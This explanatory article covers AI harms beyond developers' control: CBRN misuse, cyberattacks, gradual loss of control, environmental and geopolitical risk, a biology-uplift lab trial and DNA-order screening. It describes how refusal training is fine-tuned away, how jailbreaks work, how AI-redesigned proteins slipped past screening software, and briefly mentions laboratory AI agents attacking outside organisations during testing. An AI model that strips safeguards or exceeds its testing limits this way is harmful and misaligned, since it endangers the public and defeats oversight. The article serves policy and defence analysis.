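# Harm from AI that its developer cannot fully control: weapons, cyberattacks, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk

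## What a developer controls, and where that control ends

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the organisation that trains it and decides how to release it. The developer determines most of what the model can do and who may use it at first. Its influence weakens once the model is finished, because other people, firms and governments adapt the model, copy it, compete over it and use it for their own purposes. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin (2025) examined six risks of harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and concluded that many of them "lie outside the control of model developers". Harm from what others do with, or because of, a finished model is called post-development or downstream harm.

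Five of Chin's six risks fit that description at least in part. Someone may use a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or to break into computer systems and damage them. As AI takes over the work on which economies, states and cultures depend, people may slowly lose their influence over them, which researchers call gradual loss of control. The data centres that train and run models use a lot of energy, some of it from fossil fuels. Governments racing to lead in AI may make war between them more likely.

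Weapons and cyberattacks normally involve misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses an AI system to help cause it. Gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk are mostly structural harms, which normally nobody intends and which result from many actors' combined ordinary choices. These categories overlap, since a government can deliberately use AI surveillance to take power away from its citizens, and a state in an AI race can order a cyberattack on a rival's weapons. The distinction matters for prevention because the threat of prison may deter someone who plans to cause harm, but it doesn't deter a million firms that each use AI to save a little money on payroll.

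Chin's remaining risk is sudden loss of control, or AI takeover, in which a system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and acts against them. It falls outside the subject of downstream harm because its remedies are mainly up to developers. The main measure Chin describes is to halt development when models come close to automating AI research at a dangerous level, and few outsiders could do anything after a takeover.

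The break-ins of 2026, in which laboratories' own AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing, are a different problem because the developers ran the agents themselves and set the limits on what they could reach.

### Chin's classification

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions.

- Intent: whether someone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether a model succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
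- Entity: whether people, AI systems or a combination of the two bring the harm about.
- Polarity: whether a single agent causes it, or several agents through their interaction.
- Linearity: whether cause leads to effect along a direct path, or through feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: whether the consequences stay mostly with those involved in the activity (internalised) or spill over onto third parties (externalised).
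- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or follows from some earlier effect.

"Variable" marks a dimension that Chin does not consider specifically relevant to the risk in question.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
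| Cyberattacks | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental harm | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
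| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

The entries under reach are hard to reconcile with Chin's definition. Chin classes CBRN harm as internalised, yet the people a biological weapon kills have usually had no part in making or releasing it. Chin's historical precedent is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, none of whom took part in the attack. The label could fit if an attacker's target counted as a party to the attack, but that would still leave out anyone who later catches a contagious disease from the target. Nor would it explain why Chin also labels sudden loss of control "internalized", since the example given ends in human extinction.

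In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the activity that caused it, so whoever causes it has too little reason to prevent it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers bear only some of the potential cost of AI's risks and have limited incentives to invest in protecting society. Chin recommends tools for externalised risks such as impact assessments and better-designed incentives, but anyone who followed the table literally would not think of using them against weapons or cyberattacks.

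Chin classifies gradual loss of control inconsistently, describing both competency and order as variable in the text but listing them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. The text is probably more accurate. Chin's example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows from mass unemployment, and Chin's pathway to gradual loss of control also starts with AI displacing workers, so the harm can hardly be only first-order. Chin's precedent, a stock-market crash in which trading algorithms reacted to one another, also suggests that competency varies, because it looks more like a failure than a job done too well.

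Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and assigns no probabilities to any of the risks. Intent and linearity are easier to defend than reach, and they are the most useful dimensions because they separate harms that someone could catch and punish from harms that nobody is planning. Chin's sketches of how each harm unfolds support this distinction. Against weapons and cyberattacks, a developer can weaken the dangerous capability and others can strengthen the defences. Chin finds little that a developer can do about gradual loss of control, since the danger comes from a generally capable model, which is what most people want. Environmental harm comes from the data centre and its power supply, regardless of the model's capabilities. The relevant measures for geopolitical risk have more to do with relations between states than with AI.

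### Why control ends

A developer has a good deal of control before release. It can decline to build a dangerous capability, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also keep the model on its own servers and have customers send requests to it there, which lets it filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts. Measures built into a model or its service to block harmful use are called safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups safeguards with decisions about what to build and who gets access to it, and calls them all capability-modifying interventions. It also points out that these interventions can block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A model that will not discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease.

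A developer gives up most of this power when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. The developer no longer sees the requests, has no accounts to close and cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says there is "no undo button" for open-weight models.

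Safeguards inside the model remain after release, but they are easy to remove. A small team can cheaply undo refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. This can also happen by accident. The Centre for Future Generations describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Some safeguards last longer. Bernardi and colleagues mention unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists effective unlearning as something for researchers to develop, and warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. Users can also "jailbreak" closed models by wording a request so that it gets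 past the safeguards.

A developer can also lose control of weights that it meant to restrict. In 2023 Meta began to share its Llama model with researchers on request, and within a week someone had posted the weights online. A theft would have much the same outcome for the developer as this leak.

Even if one company guarded its weights perfectly, it would not control other developers, some of which add no safeguards at all, often because safeguards can make a product worse. The French company Mistral has released some of its weights without safeguards and presented this as a way for users to work out their own moderation. A country that requires safeguards cannot impose them on developers elsewhere, and voluntary schemes also have gaps. In August 2026, the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models covered closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight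 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

More developers face this choice as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3's training took.

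Even if the leading developers hold a dangerous model back, another developer may release a comparable one. The Centre for Future Generations gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high CBRN risk and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1. The two models were roughly comparable in general capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results, R1 scores 142 and Opus 4 scores 143, with wide margins of error. This casts doubt on the Centre's claim that R1 was more capable, though a general score doesn't measure how useful either model would be to a weapon-maker.

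Epoch also estimated in May 2026 that, in general, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That equals 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up even if its estimated score is lower, provided the difference is not statistically significant. If the open model's estimated score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

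These numbers probably understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into something nearer eight. (For cyber tasks alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has six to seven months.)

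The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its wide availability. The general lag is only a rough estimate of this window, since a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower than average. But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer that holds a model back gives the rest of the world months rather than years to adapt, unless its competitors hold back as well.

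Customers can weaken a developer's control without meaning any harm. Many build larger systems around a model, adding their own tools, memory and instructions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that when these additions significantly increase what the model can do, the system's builder becomes an important point of control alongside the developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, points out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model works inside a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting.

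All of these difficulties concern safeguards that somebody removes, evades or never installs. Harm from the combined effect of many lawful uses would remain even if every safeguard worked, because refusals and filters are designed to stop requests that are harmful in themselves. A firm that asks a model to process its invoices is doing nothing wrong, but if enough firms do it, many people may lose their jobs and with them much of their economic influence. Likewise, a single query uses little electricity, and a government that funds AI research usually has respectable reasons. The developer could sell less or train less, but a competitor would probably take over its customers.

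These limits on control do not excuse developers. Chin accepts that prevention should begin with them but objects to stopping there. The case for starting with developers rests on the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places the duty to prevent a harm on whoever could do so at the lowest cost. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) held developers and governments primarily responsible for most risks.

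### Acting after release

Bernardi and colleagues ask what a society can still do once a capability has spread. They divide the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one person to trick them into giving away access.

In the development step, a company builds a general-purpose model that happens to write very convincing messages. Diffusion follows when the model becomes available to users, including a criminal. In the use step, the criminal sends automated messages to the staff of, say, an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one of them and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon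 or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

A developer's own measures act before a capability is developed or before it spreads. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm expected from a capability that has already spread. They distinguish three forms of adaptation by where each interrupts the chain of events leading to harm.

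Avoidance comes just before the harmful use and makes it harder or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find. The state can make punishment likely enough that the criminal reconsiders. This counts as avoidance because the threat deters the criminal before the crime, even though the punishment comes after it.

The company assumes that phishing messages will be sent and tries to make them fail. It trains its staff to recognise phishing and installs software that warns them of suspicious emails. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and require a colleague's approval each time, so that deceiving one employee is not enough to get access.

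Remedy limits the harm once the criminal has the files. If the company kept some false documents on its servers, the buyer cannot be sure what it has bought. Documents are often hard to understand without the know-how of the people who wrote them, so the government can also make it less attractive for those people to work for the foreign state. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers, Bernardi applies the same scheme to a more everyday financial scam, where better spam filters are the defence and insurance or compensation for victims is the remedy.

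Nobody in this example needs the developer's help or has to know which model the criminal used. Adaptation therefore still works when the weights are public, and it doesn't restrict harmless uses of the model. But each measure addresses only a narrow range of harms. Phishing training does nothing about a virus, whereas a safeguard in the model can in principle reduce several kinds of misuse at once while it lasts.

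The scheme also applies to harm caused without malice. Bernardi and colleagues use it for institutions that hand over more and more decisions to AI simply because it seems more efficient. It fits environmental harm and geopolitical risk less well, because that damage can begin before anyone uses the model. A data centre draws power while the model is still in training, and rival governments may react to a model that does not yet exist. One can still ask who could avoid, defend against or remedy these harms, but they would have to intervene in the data centre or the race between governments rather than in somebody's use of the model.

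Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help identify measures, and do not claim that the ones they list would work. Bengio and colleagues report that many such measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated.

Precedents suggest that societies can adapt to new dangers, but that it may take a long time. Bernardi cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. Measures against smoking took decades to put in place after people widely understood the danger. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep adapting, by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it worked. An adaptation window of some months leaves little time for this. Developers can lengthen the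 window somewhat through staged release, opening a model to more users step by step so that banks, hospitals and governments have time to prepare before everyone has access.

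## Biological weapons: a laboratory trial with novices

How urgently others need to prepare for AI-assisted biological weapons depends partly on uplift, meaning how much more someone achieves with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. The largest public attempt to measure uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in performance between novices who had AI models and novices who had only the internet.

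### The trial

The researchers recruited 153 people who had spent at most two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from a biological field. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' usefulness, not the classifiers.

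Over eight weeks the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled viral reverse genetics, the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which of the materials on hand they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

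Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

The AI group did better at cell culture, one of the core tasks, which 53 of its members completed, compared with 42 in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

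### What the result rules out

The AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. They are hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase, at least for these models and users over eight weeks of work.

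The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

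Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The range includes 1, so AI may have made no difference or even slightly lowered the success rate, though the estimated probability that it helped is about 86%. This post-hoc analysis, which the researchers added because so few people had finished, deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen beforehand. In the same model, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence of three tasks is only about 1.3, far below the nearly threefold gain that multiplying 1.4 across the tasks would suggest.

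The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish. But the steps aren't 22 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the early ones.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt to make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise at home, get help from other people and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

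### Newer models and more experienced users

The trial's result contrasts with the models' high scores on written tests. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group could use o3, but 73 of its 77 members failed to complete the core tasks.

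Part of the explanation is that novices get less out of a model than it is capable of. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a written virology test of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices may have used older models than those at the top of that range, so part of the gap may reflect the difference in models. In the trial, similarly, people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

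The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one core task, which required choosing the right materials on a computer and then doing the work by hand. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had requested several items, only some of which were right. The reanalysis found that only 29 began their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

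This matters because better models can correct bad advice more easily than poor lab technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people had started with the right materials and method and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

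No wet-lab trial that gave novices 2026 models appears to have been published by late 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested five AI agents built on newer models, using a computer-based task. The agents received the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions, mostly of the kind that arise in drug discovery and genomics, and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. Someone who can supply such a hint will presumably get more help from these agents than a novice will.

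For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the trial's results came out. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After seeing the results, they expected only a small change in a repeat with 2026 models, with 7% completing the tasks. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Because they misjudged the first trial so badly, their forecast for the second deserves little weight.

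Developers are more worried about people who already have skills and money. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and was unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise.

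MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. This does not necessarily contradict the trial, because the models are newer and a company may treat a model as dangerous when it cannot show that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe several such precautionary decisions in 2025. Outsiders have trouble checking these judgements because developers withhold some results as too sensitive to publish.

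The wider evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless substitutes for the steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. They also cite earlier, mostly small studies that found little or no effect. Researchers normally have to use harmless substitutes because a realistic experiment could break the law or an international treaty.

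Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies whom the AI is helping. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, so their result does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist or a state programme. It is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not remove the practical obstacles for complete beginners. Those models are now out of date, even for people who can get only open-weight models. If open models trail closed ones by months, as Epoch AI estimates, anyone could already download models of roughly the same general capability as those in the trial in 2026.

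### Chatbots and biological design tools

A chatbot learns mainly from text and helps a person find information, plan work and understand what went wrong. A biological design tool learns from biological data such as genetic sequences and proposes new molecules or predicts how they will behave. Roughly speaking, chatbots could let more people attempt something dangerous, while design tools could expand what skilled people can make. The trial in Cambridge tested only general-purpose models.

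A few large companies make the leading chatbots, whereas university groups make many of the biological design tools and often publish them for other scientists to use. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11 tools, had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools had both properties.

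Academic developers can also take precautions. Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* reports that in August 2026 a team led from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data. Of the 302 designs it tested, 16 worked. Two biosecurity experts warned in the same journal that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of AI-designed viruses.

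It isn't clear how much this result helps anyone design something really new. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the result to training a language model on many copies of one poem, prompting it with the opening line and then marvelling that it can write poetry. But eukaryote still wants such work to stop. Once a tool is public, its users may be able to undo the exclusion of dangerous data, much as they can undo a chatbot's refusal training.

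AI agents are making the distinction less sharp. In tests reported in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), agents managed the first steps of using design tools. Such help could let people with less expertise use the tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents increasingly to coordinate several tools across a whole project (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). The developer of a closed chatbot can refuse to let it operate a risky tool, but cannot add safeguards to someone else's tool.

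### Where other parties can act

A plan from a chatbot or a design from a biological tool does no harm until somebody makes what it describes. That takes premises, equipment and materials, and the people who control them can ask questions or refuse, whichever model was used. Universities and companies decide who may work in their laboratories, suppliers decide whom they sell to, and makers of synthetic DNA can check orders. These are forms of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance.

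Hong and colleagues gave every participant a laboratory and materials, which a supplier or university might deny an attacker, so the trial did not test how well such controls work. The low completion rate therefore came from the difficulty of the work alone, and a novice outside the trial would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials.

Skill is harder to withhold. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while expert judgement takes years. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. The trial partly supports their argument, since 55% of the internet group mastered cell culture without a teacher. But only 5 of the 76 people in that group completed all the core tasks, so someone who has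 learned one technique may still be far from able to carry out the whole sequence. Inexperience still stops most beginners, though it would be unwise to count on this lasting as models improve and people practise.

Anthropic also worries about well-resourced groups, which may already have a laboratory and legitimate suppliers. Controls on materials and premises do less against these groups, so measures that work after a release matter more. Bengio and colleagues list better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, all of which would help against natural outbreaks too. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up research on medicines and vaccines.

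## Biological weapons: screening DNA orders

Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually buy it from a company that makes it to order. The customer sends the sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the people who place them, before the company ships anything.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2009, several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

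### How a seller checks an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags anything similar enough to an entry. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, and the protein they encode. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so comparing proteins can recognise a dangerous one even when its DNA looks unfamiliar.

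Sellers check orders for stretches of DNA called sequences of concern. The definition in the US government's 2024 framework, reproduced on OMB.report, covered sequences whose best match belonged to an organism or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. Without that exception, sellers would flag many harmless orders, because dangerous microbes share a lot of ordinary genes with their harmless relatives.

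The seller also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If the software flags an order, a member of staff looks into these details before the company decides whether to fill it. The synthesis executive Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, notes that these checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally mean turning a customer away. Human judgement is hard to avoid because somebody who orders a gene from a dangerous virus may well be working on a vaccine against it.

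### A test with AI-designed proteins

Comparison with a database works best when a dangerous protein resembles one already listed. AI design tools can propose proteins with quite different sequences that might still do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such proteins would get past the screening software that DNA sellers use. Two of the researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had written a first technical report on the problem in October 2023 (Horvitz, *The Paraphrase Project*). The team for the 2025 paper also included people from DNA sellers and makers of screening software.

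Wittmann and colleagues took 72 proteins of concern, including the poison ricin, and used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants. They then ran the variants through four screening programs. The programs could not detect the redesigned proteins reliably, and some did much worse than others. Thousands of variants passed without being flagged.

The makers of the software then updated it. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as closest to the original protein in structure and probable function. They caught a smaller share of the rest of the 70,000 variants.

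Nobody in the study made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't known how many would have been toxic. Some variants in the missed 3% may not work, and some that were predicted not to work may work. The study is strong evidence that the old software had a gap and that an update closed most of it, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the gap was.

The researchers left the most sensitive data and methods out of the published paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, holds them and grants access in tiers after a committee reviews who is asking and why. This lets other specialists check and extend the work without giving a test set to people who want to evade the screening software.

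Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that screening companies released their fixes before the paper appeared, but somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure sellers install them. The researchers have since returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).

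### Why the weakest seller matters most

A software update does nothing at a company that doesn't screen orders. Suppose ten companies sell DNA (the figures in this example are invented). In market A, nine companies each catch 99% of dangerous orders and the tenth doesn't screen. In market B, all ten screen, but their software catches only 80%.

| Invented example | Average detection | Buyer's chance of success at the weakest seller | Buyer's chance of success at a random seller |
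|---|---|---|---|
| Market A: nine sellers at 99%, one at 0% | 89.1% | 100% | 10.9% |
| Market B: ten sellers at 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Market A has the better average, but a malicious buyer who knows which company doesn't screen will always succeed by ordering from it. Improving screening at the other nine from 99% to 99.9% wouldn't affect that buyer, whereas getting the tenth to use the mediocre software would cut the buyer's chance of success from 100% to 20%.

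The last column shows that the risk also depends heavily on what the buyer knows. If the buyer has to guess which company to try, market A is safer than market B. But a buyer who can guess again after each refusal will eventually reach the tenth company, unless one of the nine reports the first attempt and the police act on it.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set goals that reflect both points. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which companies might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The plan depends on this secrecy because 80% coverage could still leave one company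 in five not screening.

The market is also international. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and argues that customers could avoid screening rules that applied only in America by ordering from elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. That could work for companies that export a lot, but a small firm with only local customers would have no reason to change.

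### The rules in late 2026

The United States first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how a 2023 revision became the basis for funding requirements. Under the framework the White House published in April 2024, anyone with federal money for life-science research was to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from companies that screened orders.

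On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace this framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, which left sellers unsure what to prepare for. The 2024 framework had scheduled a change for 13 October 2026 that would widen the definition of sequences of concern to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before that date.

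The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both software and suppliers. Under the earlier system, companies largely vouched for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

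These penalties are real, but they apply only to people with federal grants. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy helps against a malicious buyer without a grant only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers decide to screen everyone's orders. In the invented example, it may improve screening at the nine companies without changing anything at the tenth. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

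Only Congress can require every seller in the country to screen orders. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the commerce committee. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, it provides for audits and for fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

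The proposal has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories of an open letter in June 2026 that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. AI developers have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate and pay for, though that doesn't make it a bad one. Many of those other companies want it too. Gammack complains that a provider that skips screening may win the order, so firms that screen pay for it and may also lose business.

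The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act, mainly to make the health biotechnology industry more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The proposal would also introduce common screening and reporting duties for synthesis machines and certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. National rules in the EU currently differ or do not exist, which is given as a reason for acting in the text published by the Council of the EU. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* reported in June 2026 that the main regulation was still awaiting translation before formal scrutiny could begin. The Council had agreed a position only on a companion directive, which does not contain the screening duties. European sellers will therefore probably not have to comply for years.

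The British government published guidance in October 2024 that asks sellers and machine makers to screen but does not require it. Hopkins lists the United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand among the places with initiatives parallel to the American one.

### Gaps, and proposals for closing them

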